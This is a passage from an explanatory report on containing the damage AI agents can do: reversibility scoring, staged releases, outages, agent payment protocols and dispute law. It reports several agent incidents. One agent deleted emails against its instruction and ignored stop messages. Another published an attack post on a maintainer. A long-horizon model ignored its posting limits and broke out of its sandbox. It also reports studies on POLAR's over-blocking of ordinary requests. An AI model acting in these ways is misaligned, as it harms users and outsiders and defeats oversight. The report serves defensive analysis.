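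Letting the tool's maker choose the compensating action answers part of the objection. The agent can no longer pick the wrong remedy for a known action, though somebody still has to notice that the action needs a remedy.

### Looking for a way back before acting

In POLAR, a person specifies in advance, for each tool that changes something, whether and how its effects can be undone, so the system doesn't rely on the model's judgement. These rules sort actions into classes much like those of Zhai and colleagues. Each possible way of undoing an action gets a score between 0 and 1, based on the rule writer's confidence in the rule and the share lost, for instance through a fee.

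| What the rule states | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly undoes the action | *w* | None among the airline tools |
| The same tool can undo it while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a reservation |
| Another action partly makes up for it | *w*(1 − *l*) | Changing a flight and paying the price difference |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
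| It reaches someone outside | 0 | Sending a certificate by email |

If undoing an action takes several steps, the action gets the lowest of their scores, because one missing step is enough to prevent the undo. In its standard form, POLAR refuses any action that scores below 0.80. Suppose *w* is 0.95 for cancelling the flight. If the fee counts as a 10% loss, the score is 0.855 and the agent may book. If it counts as 20%, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking. The email to the colleague scores zero, so POLAR would block it even if the rest of the trip had been arranged without problems.

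This is a serious limitation, because people often want an agent to do things that can't be undone. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the same kinds of customer service task, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations. For the four weaker models, airline scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one of these gains was too uncertain to count when the researchers compared matching runs. The two strongest models scored lower on airline tasks, and their shop scores fell by more than 0.2.

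The shop results make sense given what POLAR blocked there. The actions it blocked most often included returns, exchanges and cancellations of pending orders, which are irreversible but are also ordinary customer requests.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, the researchers allowed only actions with an exact inverse. No airline tool has one, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak model that makes many mistakes may score better because it changes less. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show an advantage over refusing almost everything, and that the benchmark score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

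POLAR also depends on someone writing the rules correctly. If they record that a booking can be cancelled but forget that it also sends an email, POLAR may approve an action it should block. It doesn't test the undo step before approving an action either, so the cancellation could still fail when somebody needs it.

Asking the user about irreversible actions seems better than refusing them all. This would bring back per-action approval only where later correction is impossible. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend stronger warnings for such actions. POLAR has a setting for asking the user, but Kang and colleagues don't report its effect on scores because their records for it conflict. POLAR's check for consent also needs work. Before asking, it searches the user's last three messages for words that suggest agreement, including "please". A customer who writes "please change my flight"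 could therefore approve an irreversible change without seeing a warning.

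## Releasing AI-written changes in stages

A compensation repairs harm that has already happened, so it helps to limit how many people are harmed. Once a colleague has reviewed and merged the billing agent's fix, for example, the company can give the new version to a small share of its customers and see how it performs before anyone else gets it. Engineers call this a canary release. It tests what the code does whether or not the reviewer understood it, so it looks especially useful when agents write more code than people can read.

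### Who gets the change first

Large software companies often divide their users or machines into groups called rings and release a change to one ring after another. Microsoft's changes normally go first to a test ring with no customer data, then to the company's own staff, and then to customers. The process has five rings and takes several days, according to an incident report quoted in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*.

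Each ring needs enough time for problems to appear. The security company CrowdStrike began releasing its threat-detection updates in stages after a disastrous one in 2024. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company collects data from each ring during a "bake-in time" and looks for crashes, jumps in false alarms and slower performance. It then moves the update to the next ring or rolls it back.

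For billing software, a company would probably measure failed requests and slow responses, along with business figures such as the number of charges per order. It should compare the canary group with customers using the old version at the same time. A comparison with the previous day is less reliable because a sale or a holiday can also change the figures.

With automatic rollback, software makes this comparison and returns the canary group to the old version if a measure passes a set limit. This can be quick because the old version is still running for everyone else and no one has to be awake to start the rollback.

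A feature flag is a switch that turns a change on or off without a new release. The company can install the billing fix everywhere with the flag off, turn it on for 1% of customers, and turn it off again within seconds if something goes wrong. Turning it off works only if the old code is still in the program and can handle any data the new code has written. If the company turns the flag on for everyone at once, it loses the benefit of a staged release because every customer gets the change untested.

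### How long a fault takes to show

Suppose the billing service handles a million requests an hour and the canary group gets 1% of them, or 10,000. Normally 0.1% of requests fail, or about 10 an hour in that group. If the new version raises the failure rate to 0.2%, the group will have about 20 errors an hour.

The hourly error count varies by chance, so the company has to choose a limit. If errors occur independently, a limit of 20 errors an hour would stop a healthy version in about one hour in 290. It would stop the faulty version in its first hour 53% of the time, and within three hours about 90% of the time. A limit of 16 would stop the faulty version in its first hour 84% of the time, but would also stop a healthy version in about one hour in 20.

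Rare faults are much harder to detect. Let *b* be the normal error rate and *f* the extra rate that the fault adds. After *N* requests the fault has added about *fN* errors, while the normal count varies by about √(*bN*). For the extra errors to be three times the size of that variation, the company needs

*N* = 9*b* / *f*²

*N* is 9,000 requests for the rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the canary group handles that many in less than an hour. A fault in one request per 100,000 is 100 times rarer, but detecting it takes 10,000 times as many requests. *N* is then 90 million, and the group would need 375 days to handle them.

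A bug that would affect ten requests an hour after a full release would occur in the canary group about once every ten hours. One occurrence might be enough to reveal the bug if it produced a distinctive error message that somebody read. If it only added to the ordinary errors, nobody would notice. A double charge might not count as an error at all, because the payment service would accept both charges.

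Canary releases therefore help most with severe, obvious faults. If every request failed and rollback took ten minutes, a full release would cause about 167,000 failures and a 1% canary about 1,700. The benefit is smaller for the rise to 0.2%. A full release would cause about 170 extra errors in ten minutes. The canary might cause 30, but over three hours, because the problem takes longer to detect in a smaller group.

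### Amazon's outages and the dispute over AI

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI coding tools had contributed to at least two outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. One lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody else had to review what they did.

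Amazon replied that there had been one brief disruption, in December 2025, and that the claim of a second was "entirely false". The December disruption affected a single service, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. The company blamed a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and said the same mistake could happen with any tool or by hand. It has since required peer review for access to production systems.

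Parts of both accounts could be true, since a person can give a tool too much access and the tool can then misuse it. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what the tool did. If the tool did delete a live system, a canary release would not have helped, because the deletion never went through the release process.

The second dispute is about an outage in early March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website and app failed for about six hours and shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

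This was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). An internal document for a meeting about the four incidents originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. That reference was deleted before the meeting, according to the newspaper, which saw both versions.

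Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own explanation. Amazon also points out that the Financial Times has corrected some of its original claims.

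The deleted reference suggests that somebody at Amazon suspected a wider problem with AI-assisted changes, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to any outage. Amazon's reply is more useful because the company admitted that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Staged release is meant to limit that kind of spread, whether a person or an AI made the error.

The Financial Times reported that Amazon would afterwards require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools.

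Other reports describe a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the reset adds "controlled friction" to changes in roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers must document each change and get two reviews before releasing it, according to NDTV, citing Business Insider.

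These reports and Amazon's denial can both be true if the rules cover every change to those systems, including those written by hand. Such rules would make sensible use of reviewers' limited time by focusing it where a bad release does the most damage. But a second reviewer would catch bad advice from an old wiki only if they knew the wiki was wrong.

### More changes, more failures and more false alarms

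The March incident also shows why the failure rate of AI-assisted changes is hard to measure. An engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice can produce a change that looks entirely human-written. If that change fails, a comparison of AI-written and human-written code would count it as a failure of human-written code.

He and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by counting reverts across all the changes at one company. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, but the number per developer rose. The number matters more than the share to the people who run releases, because each bad change can cause a separate incident.

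More releases also lead to more false alarms. Suppose a team releases eight changes a day and tests each for an hour on its own 1% of traffic, with the limit of 16 errors. Even if all the changes are healthy, a false alarm will stop one about every two and a half days. If releases rise 3.1-fold, as the total number of pull requests did at that company, false alarms will occur more than once a day. Engineers who repeatedly find nothing wrong may begin to override the alarms, much as users get used to clicking "allow".

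Raising the limit to 20 would reduce false alarms to about one every 12 days, but nearly half of the versions with the doubled error rate would then pass their first hour. Longer tests would detect more faults with fewer false alarms, but would slow releases. A company that uses agents mainly to release more changes may be reluctant to accept the delay.

In its October 2026 guidelines, Amazon warned its engineers that counts of code changes, code reviews and AI use are "deeply flawed" measures of success when they have no connection to results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

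### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 shows what can happen without staged release, although it didn't involve coding agents. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent a file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software that monitors for attacks. The file contained new patterns to look for, and the computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) says the file affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

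The failure occurred because the new type of detection pattern had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read a value there. One pattern in the July file required a specific value, and Falcon tried to read it from beyond the end of the list. This crashed the whole computer because part of Falcon runs inside the core of Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic check passed the file because the check was written as if Falcon supplied 21 values.

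CrowdStrike had reasons to trust the file. The pattern type had passed a stress test in March, and the company had released four earlier patterns of that type without trouble. But none of the four had used the 21st field, so those successes provided no evidence about it.

CrowdStrike already released Falcon itself in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered the pattern files, which the company updates quickly to keep up with new attacks. CrowdStrike stresses that the file was configuration data, not code, but configuration can also crash a computer. A company has a similar gap if it releases code in stages but changes feature flags for everyone at once.

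A canary release would very probably have caught this fault, because it was severe and appeared soon after a computer loaded the file. But the monitoring software would have had to treat missing data as a warning sign, since a crashed computer stops sending data.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but it didn't restart those that had crashed. Someone had to start each one in safe mode and delete the file, as GeekWire describes. The work was manual unless an administrator could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. On the second day, Microsoft released a USB tool to speed it up, SecurityWeek reported.

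CrowdStrike withdrew the file in 78 minutes, but its customers took up to ten days to repair their computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it was roughly back to normal by 29 July.

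Releasing CrowdStrike's faulty file in stages would have reduced the number of repairs without making each one easier. If the file had reached only 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would still have needed fixing. CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where to install these updates. Customers who wait have more time to learn that a file is faulty, but they go longer without protection against new attacks.

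### Faults that pass every stage

On 12 November 2026, most users of Microsoft's email service Exchange Online lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. According to Microsoft's explanation in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the faulty change that caused the outage had passed through staged release in July and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

The fault appeared only under certain heavy loads and was worse on newer servers with more processor cores. Microsoft had mostly run its load tests on weaker servers. In November, traffic from Teams, the company's chat app, moved to the affected servers while nearly 14% of them were out of service. When servers failed, their work went to the others, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of them had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage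 and Reveals Three Factors*. A canary release lasting a few days would probably have missed this fault, because those conditions didn't occur together until November.

The delay also made rollback harder. Microsoft's normal tools couldn't quickly reverse a change made months earlier, so engineers had to write an update that restored the old behaviour. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how they took servers out of service in groups, restarted them, installed the update, restarted them again and returned them to service. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause.

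The emails were mostly recoverable. Microsoft extended the period for retrying delayed Exchange Online messages from 24 to 48 hours and found no business messages permanently lost. Other effects were harder to correct. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for cancer.

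The release system can also fail. In the earlier outage that TechRadar describes, a defect in Microsoft's deployment software sent a change to every ring at once. Even a properly staged update can overload something that all customers share, and so harm customers whose own machines haven't received it. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a gradual update to its cloud platform, Azure, sent too many requests to a service that manages network gateways in several regions, in an incident that ended on 1 October 2026.

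Several other kinds of fault can escape a canary release or do lasting harm during one:

- Slow data corruption can happen without any errors. Suppose the billing fix makes every invoice slightly too low, and the canary group generates 500 invoices an hour. After a week there are 84,000 wrong invoices. Turning off the feature flag prevents more of them, but the company still has to correct the old ones, in a database that has changed since.
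- Some database changes work in only one direction. If the new version deletes a column that the old version needs, the company can't simply go back. The two versions usually share a database, so the deletion can also break the service for the 99% of customers outside the canary group. It's safer to add the new column first, keep both up to date for a few weeks, and delete the old one when nobody expects to need it.
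- A security hole usually has no effect on error rates until somebody exploits it. An attacker is unlikely to find it during a one-hour test on 1% of traffic. Rolling back later closes the hole but doesn't recover any data that an attacker has already copied.
- The first users get the faulty version. If the billing fix also sends refunds, the canary group receives real money, and turning off the flag doesn't bring it back. The company could first let the new version calculate the refunds without sending them, and have someone check a sample against the customers' actual charges.

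## Payments by agents: spending limits, single-use cards and chargebacks

Some payments are easier to reverse than a mistaken refund. If a shopper pays by card and the goods never arrive, the shopper's bank can take the money back from the seller, even if the seller objects. This is called a chargeback.

Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as an irreversible action, which is too strict for card purchases because a buyer often has months to dispute one. The label fits the billing agent's refunds better, since a company can't file a chargeback against a customer. Even for purchases, chargebacks mainly deal with theft and with sellers who don't deliver what they promised, and an agent that buys the wrong thing from an honest seller doesn't fit either case well.

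### One card purchase, stage by stage

Suppose a user gives an agent a virtual card (a card number without a physical card) that works for one purchase of up to $200. She wants a ticket to a band's Saturday concert, but the agent pays $180 for a non-refundable ticket to the band's Friday concert. The payment involves her bank (the issuer), the seller, the seller's payment processor and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.

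| Stage | What happens | Who can stop or reverse it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The issuer approves the $180 and sets it aside | The issuer can decline, for example because the price is over the card's limit | A few seconds |
| Capture | The seller claims the money | The seller can cancel the sale instead | Until it claims the money, which may be immediately for a ticket |
| Settlement | The money moves to the seller's side, usually within a few days | The user can't stop it by changing her mind | Not applicable |
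| Refund | The seller sends the money back | The seller, because its terms require it or as a favour | Depends on the seller |
| Chargeback | The issuer takes the money back through the network | The user asks for it, the issuer decides whether to file it, and the seller can contest it | Often about 120 days, depending on the reason |

The user's own limits can stop the purchase only at authorisation. If she cancels the card afterwards, she prevents new charges but still owes the $180. The company that runs the agent may also have no role in the later stages. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, for example, leaves the seller and its processor responsible for settlement, refunds and chargebacks.

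An agent's purchase can fail at authorisation even when it is within the user's spending limits. Card issuers look for signs that a person is present, such as typing patterns and a familiar device, and an agent running in a data centre shows neither. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, the issuer may then send the user a one-time code that the agent can't receive, and the purchase fails. This check unintentionally reintroduces per-action approval, and it blocks correct purchases as well as wrong ones.

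### Limits the agent can't change

The newer payment programmes put the user's limits into the payment itself, so that enforcing them doesn't depend on the agent's model.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe developed for purchases in ChatGPT, uses a token that works like a single-use card. OpenAI, Stripe and Meta now maintain the protocol, and its stable version dates from 17 April 2026, according to xpay's *ACP*. In the example in the protocol's *Delegate payment*, the token is good for one purchase from one named seller, at one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. OpenAI bases the amount and expiry on what the user has selected in ChatGPT, according to its *Key concepts*. A seller therefore can't use the token to charge far more or to charge again next month. The user is protected from buying a ticket for the wrong date only if she notices the date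 when she selects it.

Visa's Intelligent Commerce issues a token tied to one agent. According to Visa, the user approves an instruction with a passkey, a login credential stored on her device, and can later update or cancel it. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of buying particular shoes for no more than $100, with the network checking each purchase against the user's limits in real time. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from independent sellers in Europe.

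Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce* reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay registers and verifies each agent before it can pay, and gives it its own token. According to Mastercard, everyone involved in the payment can see that an agent made it. Mastercard announced that in New Zealand's first such purchase, an agent bought cinema tickets with a Westpac debit card.

These limits contain losses well. The agent in the example can't spend more than $200, however badly it misunderstands the request. But a limit on price and seller would allow the Friday ticket, which costs $180 and comes from a legitimate seller.

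### What a signed record can prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record of what the user authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these records "mandates". A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a linked Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. For a purchase made while the user is away, the process works roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts both mandates with conditions, such as a maximum price. At this point they are "open", because nobody has chosen a specific purchase.
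2. The user reads and approves them on a trusted screen. A language model can't run this screen, so the agent can't alter what she sees before she signs.
3. The agent finds a ticket and signs a "closed" pair of mandates for that exact purchase, using its own key.
4. The seller checks the basket against the user's conditions. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the payment, and so does the card network where one is involved. Ordinary code has to make these checks, even if a company also uses a model.
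5. The seller and its processor return signed receipts that accept or reject the purchase.

If the user is present, she approves the exact basket and payment. This is per-action approval, but she reviews the items and price instead of a command.

A mandate would stop the agent from buying the Friday ticket only if it included a condition on the concert date. The Payment Mandate can restrict the budget, the recipients, the number of payments and the dates on which the agent may pay, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. Those dates limit only when the agent pays, so it could still buy a ticket for the wrong concert. Companies can add new kinds of condition to AP2, but someone has to define the format and the test for each, and the seller's software has to support it.

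With such a condition, the seller would reject the ticket before any money moved. Without one, the seller could use the signed record in a dispute to show that the purchase met every condition the user had approved. More precise instructions therefore block more mistakes and give the user better evidence if a check fails.

AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second basket unless it has received a rejection of the first. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, so a restored agent could still pay twice unless the credential provider keeps its own list of used mandates.

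The person deciding a dispute may not have the whole record. At a banking conference in November, panellists discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). AP2 only partly solves this problem. The Payment Mandate goes to the payment companies, but the Checkout Mandate stays with the agent and the seller. An automatic way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate would be very useful, according to AP2's documentation, but the current version includes neither that nor rules for resolving disputes.

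*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, argues that disputes also need evidence of how the agent interpreted its instructions and why it chose one option over another. The user's original request would probably be more useful evidence, because an agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as the PocketOS case showed, and a seller who filled the order correctly has little to do with those reasons.

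### Did the user authorise the mistake?

If a thief had used the card to buy the ticket, the user would probably lose nothing. US law limits her share of unauthorised charges to $50 on a credit card and typically $500 on a debit card. Card networks go further with "zero liability" rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains.

Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits the user's share of a debit loss based on how quickly she reports the transfer. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a trade group's white paper, her share is at most $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, and $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that, her share may have no cap.

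According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, Regulation E treats a payment as authorised if the consumer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. For credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

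Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and banks largely clear, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls it unclear at best whether giving an agent access counts as this kind of authority. If the agent simply makes a mistake, Goodwin's reading seems more likely to prevail, because the user chose the agent and asked it to buy a ticket. The question is harder if an attacker hijacks the agent through prompt injection, because the user never meant to give the attacker any authority. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, but a signed mandate could make that fairly easy.

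A user can also withdraw an agent's authority by notifying her bank. Later payments by the agent may then count as unauthorised, but this doesn't affect the ticket it has already bought.

Credit card holders can also use Regulation Z to dispute goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, normally within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. In the example, the user's case is weak because the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered. She would have a strong case if the seller had advertised the Friday concert as Saturday's. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, though the card networks' own rules may allow a chargeback.

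In a harder example from Goodwin, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags before her connection. She could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition of her request. That argument seems reasonable against the company that supplied the agent, but less so against an airline that never saw the request.

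European law creates much the same difficulty. Banks in the EU must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and customers have up to 13 months to report one. The EU also requires strong customer authentication, typically two separate proofs of identity, for many online payments. Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks* that once a customer has authenticated a payment, liability for fraud moves from the seller to the issuer. The remaining disputes are mostly ones in which the real customer paid and then objects. According to TinyFish, Visa's European agent purchases use passkeys that meet the EU requirement, so a user who approved "a ticket under $200" would find it hard to claim that she had authorised nothing.

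EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which helps when an agent makes a bad choice. The user could return the wrong shoes this way, but the rule doesn't cover the concert because it excludes leisure events on a fixed date.

### Rules on agents' mistakes in 2026

When the Consumer Bankers Association published its paper in January, US federal regulators and most state regulators had not issued specific guidance on payments by agents. In October, *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) still described the legal protections as "murky". Card networks have acted sooner, but their policies differ.

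Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). According to Goodwin's summary, a company that offers such payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. But the cardholder is responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted by TinyFish). If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the user is therefore in the same position as someone who clicked on Friday by mistake.

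Mastercard's public rules for processing payments didn't mention agents as of April, according to FBT Gibbons, and its chargeback guide from May had no category for agents' errors, according to TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*. American Express, by contrast, has committed to covering erroneous purchases by registered agents, as reported in The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. If that includes purchases where the agent picked the wrong date, whether the user gets a refund could depend more on their choice of card than on the law.

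She could also make a claim against the company behind the agent. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that the agent can't be held responsible under existing US law. Complying with Visa's rules doesn't protect the company from such claims, and the outcome would depend on what the user asked for and what records exist. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover $180. Many online services also require arbitration and bar customers from joining class actions, so participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many small claims would succeed.

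### The same ticket without a card

Agents can also pay by instant bank transfer or with a stablecoin, a digital token whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. The table applies when the user makes no special arrangements for these payments.

| | Single-use card | Instant bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the agent could spend | $200 | The account balance or the bank's transfer limit | The balance of the wallet |
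| Ways to recover the $180 | A refund from the seller, or a chargeback | The seller agrees to return it | The seller agrees to return it |
| Who bears the cost if recovery fails | The user | The user | The user |
| Who bears the cost if it succeeds | The seller | The seller | The seller |

Transfers on the main US instant-payment systems, FedNow and RTP, are final within seconds. The user's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient doesn't have to return it. Regulation E still protects the user if a thief makes the transfer, but it doesn't give her a right to return a purchase she doesn't want.

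Stablecoin payments offer even less protection. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website automatically. The payment settles at once, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse it through the system. Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze tokens, but most require a request from a court or the police, which a buyer is unlikely to get over a mistake such as a wrong concert ticket. FBT Gibbons concludes that Regulation E doesn't protect these payments, while the Consumer Bankers Association considers it an open question whether the regulation applies to cryptocurrency.

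The user could limit her loss equally well with all three methods by putting only $200 in a separate account or wallet. The methods would then differ only in how likely she is to recover the money, and nobody seems to have published reliable figures on this for agents' mistakes. Suppose sellers refund 10% of such tickets as a favour, however the buyer paid, and chargebacks succeed in 20% of the other cases. If she pays by card, she recovers the money 28% of the time and loses $129.60 on average. With the other two methods, she recovers it 10% of the time and loses $162 on average.

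Under these assumptions, the card's advantage for an honest mistake is therefore modest, and it would disappear if every chargeback failed. The advantage would be much larger if the seller never delivered the ticket or a thief had used the card. The $32.40 difference is a loss that the seller bears instead of the user. Reselling the Friday ticket might be the user's best option, whichever way the agent paid.

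Catching the mistake before the agent pays would be better still. Goodwin recommends a confirmation step for higher-risk purchases and warnings to users about unfavourable terms. Limiting that step to non-refundable purchases would minimise interruptions.

### How far card payments can correct a mistake

Card payments are still easier to correct than most things an agent does. The spending limit applies before any money moves, and the agent can't raise it. After a payment, the user has until a known deadline to dispute it and doesn't need the seller's consent. PocketOS, by contrast, needed its hosting company to find a copy of its database. Card networks have also handled disputes for decades, and no comparable system exists for emails or deleted files.

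Sellers bear most of the cost of chargebacks in practice, and those with too many can face penalties or lose their payment processor, according to Goodwin. A large seller may be able to pass the cost to the agent's provider by contract, but a small one usually can't. This can be unfair to a small shop that delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

Genuine customers can also abuse disputes by receiving the goods and contesting the charge anyway, which sellers call "friendly fraud". In the Juniper Research analysis *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, Greenwood warns that unclear rules about agents could encourage this. A user who dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to claim that the seller didn't deliver it as agreed, because no dispute category fits her real complaint.

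Sellers may find it harder to contest fraud claims over purchases made by agents. According to Mekkaoui, Visa lets a seller overturn a fraud claim by showing earlier undisputed purchases from the same device or internet address. An agent running in a data centre may have a different device and address from its user. Signed mandates could replace some of this evidence if sellers keep them and card issuers accept them.

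Many small purchases can add up to a large loss without exceeding a per-purchase limit. A cap of $200 per purchase, with no total budget, allows an agent to spend $1,000 in 50 purchases of $20. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, launched in June 2026, is built for frequent, low-value payments by software (Financial IT, *Mastercard Launches Agent Pay for Machines to Unlock Super-Fast, Always-On Payments*). If an agent paid two cents for each query to a data service, and a bug made it send ten queries a second, it would spend $720 an hour.

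Chargebacks are of little use for such losses. If a bank spends $20 on handling a dispute, it can't sensibly examine two-cent payments one by one. A cap on total spending works much better, and Mastercard lets organisations set spending limits that its system enforces automatically. A cap of $50 a day would stop the faulty agent after about four minutes.

A refund also doesn't undo the other effects of a purchase, such as someone taking the wrong medicine that an agent ordered, or opening a surprise gift that it sent to the wrong address. To buy the concert ticket, the agent may have given the seller the user's name, email address and phone number, and the seller may have passed them to the venue. AP2 requires the agent to show only the conditions in an open mandate that are needed to check the purchase, so the seller needn't see the rest, but AP2 can't retrieve contact details after a refund.

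## Messages, posts and intrusions that reached outsiders

Card networks have rules for taking money back from a seller, but no comparable procedure exists for recalling an email, a public post or a stolen file. In 2026 agents deleted a user's email, publicly attacked a volunteer and broke into the computers of organisations unrelated to their tasks. Outsiders had to do part of the repair work, and they sometimes noticed the problem before the people running the agents did.

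### Told to confirm first

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can instruct through a chat app. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected it to her main inbox. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it deleted more than 200 emails.

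Yue noticed the deletion in progress, but the agent kept deleting despite the messages she sent from her phone, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Willison describes her screenshot, which shows the agent's plan to trash everything older than a certain date that wasn't on its keep list. If the emails only went to the trash, she could probably restore most of them, and her correspondents may never have noticed.

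Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to the loss of Yue's instruction during context compaction, in which the software compresses older text when a long session fills the model's context. But Gizmodo reports that the agent afterwards said it remembered the instruction and had violated it. The agent's account is no better evidence here than it was at PocketOS, so compaction may still be the right explanation. In either case, the approval rule existed only as text for the model to follow. A login that let the agent read emails but not delete them would have blocked deletion even if the agent had lost the instruction.

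### An attack on a maintainer

In the same month, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request offering a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). According to 404 Media, the agent accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" in the post.

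Review kept the agent's code out of Matplotlib, but apparently nobody reviewed what the agent published on its website. Its operator later came forward anonymously. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, according to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

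Shambaugh learned of the attack from the agent's reply within about a day of publication. The operator left the agent running for six more days and didn't explain why.

Ars Technica then published a story about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never said. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the writers used a chatbot that couldn't open his blog and made up plausible quotations instead. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and withdrew the story. Shambaugh had to correct a news outlet as well as answer the agent, and neither correction will reach everyone who read the original claims.

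### A result that others had already used

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and got past the block. Earlier models had given up at that point.

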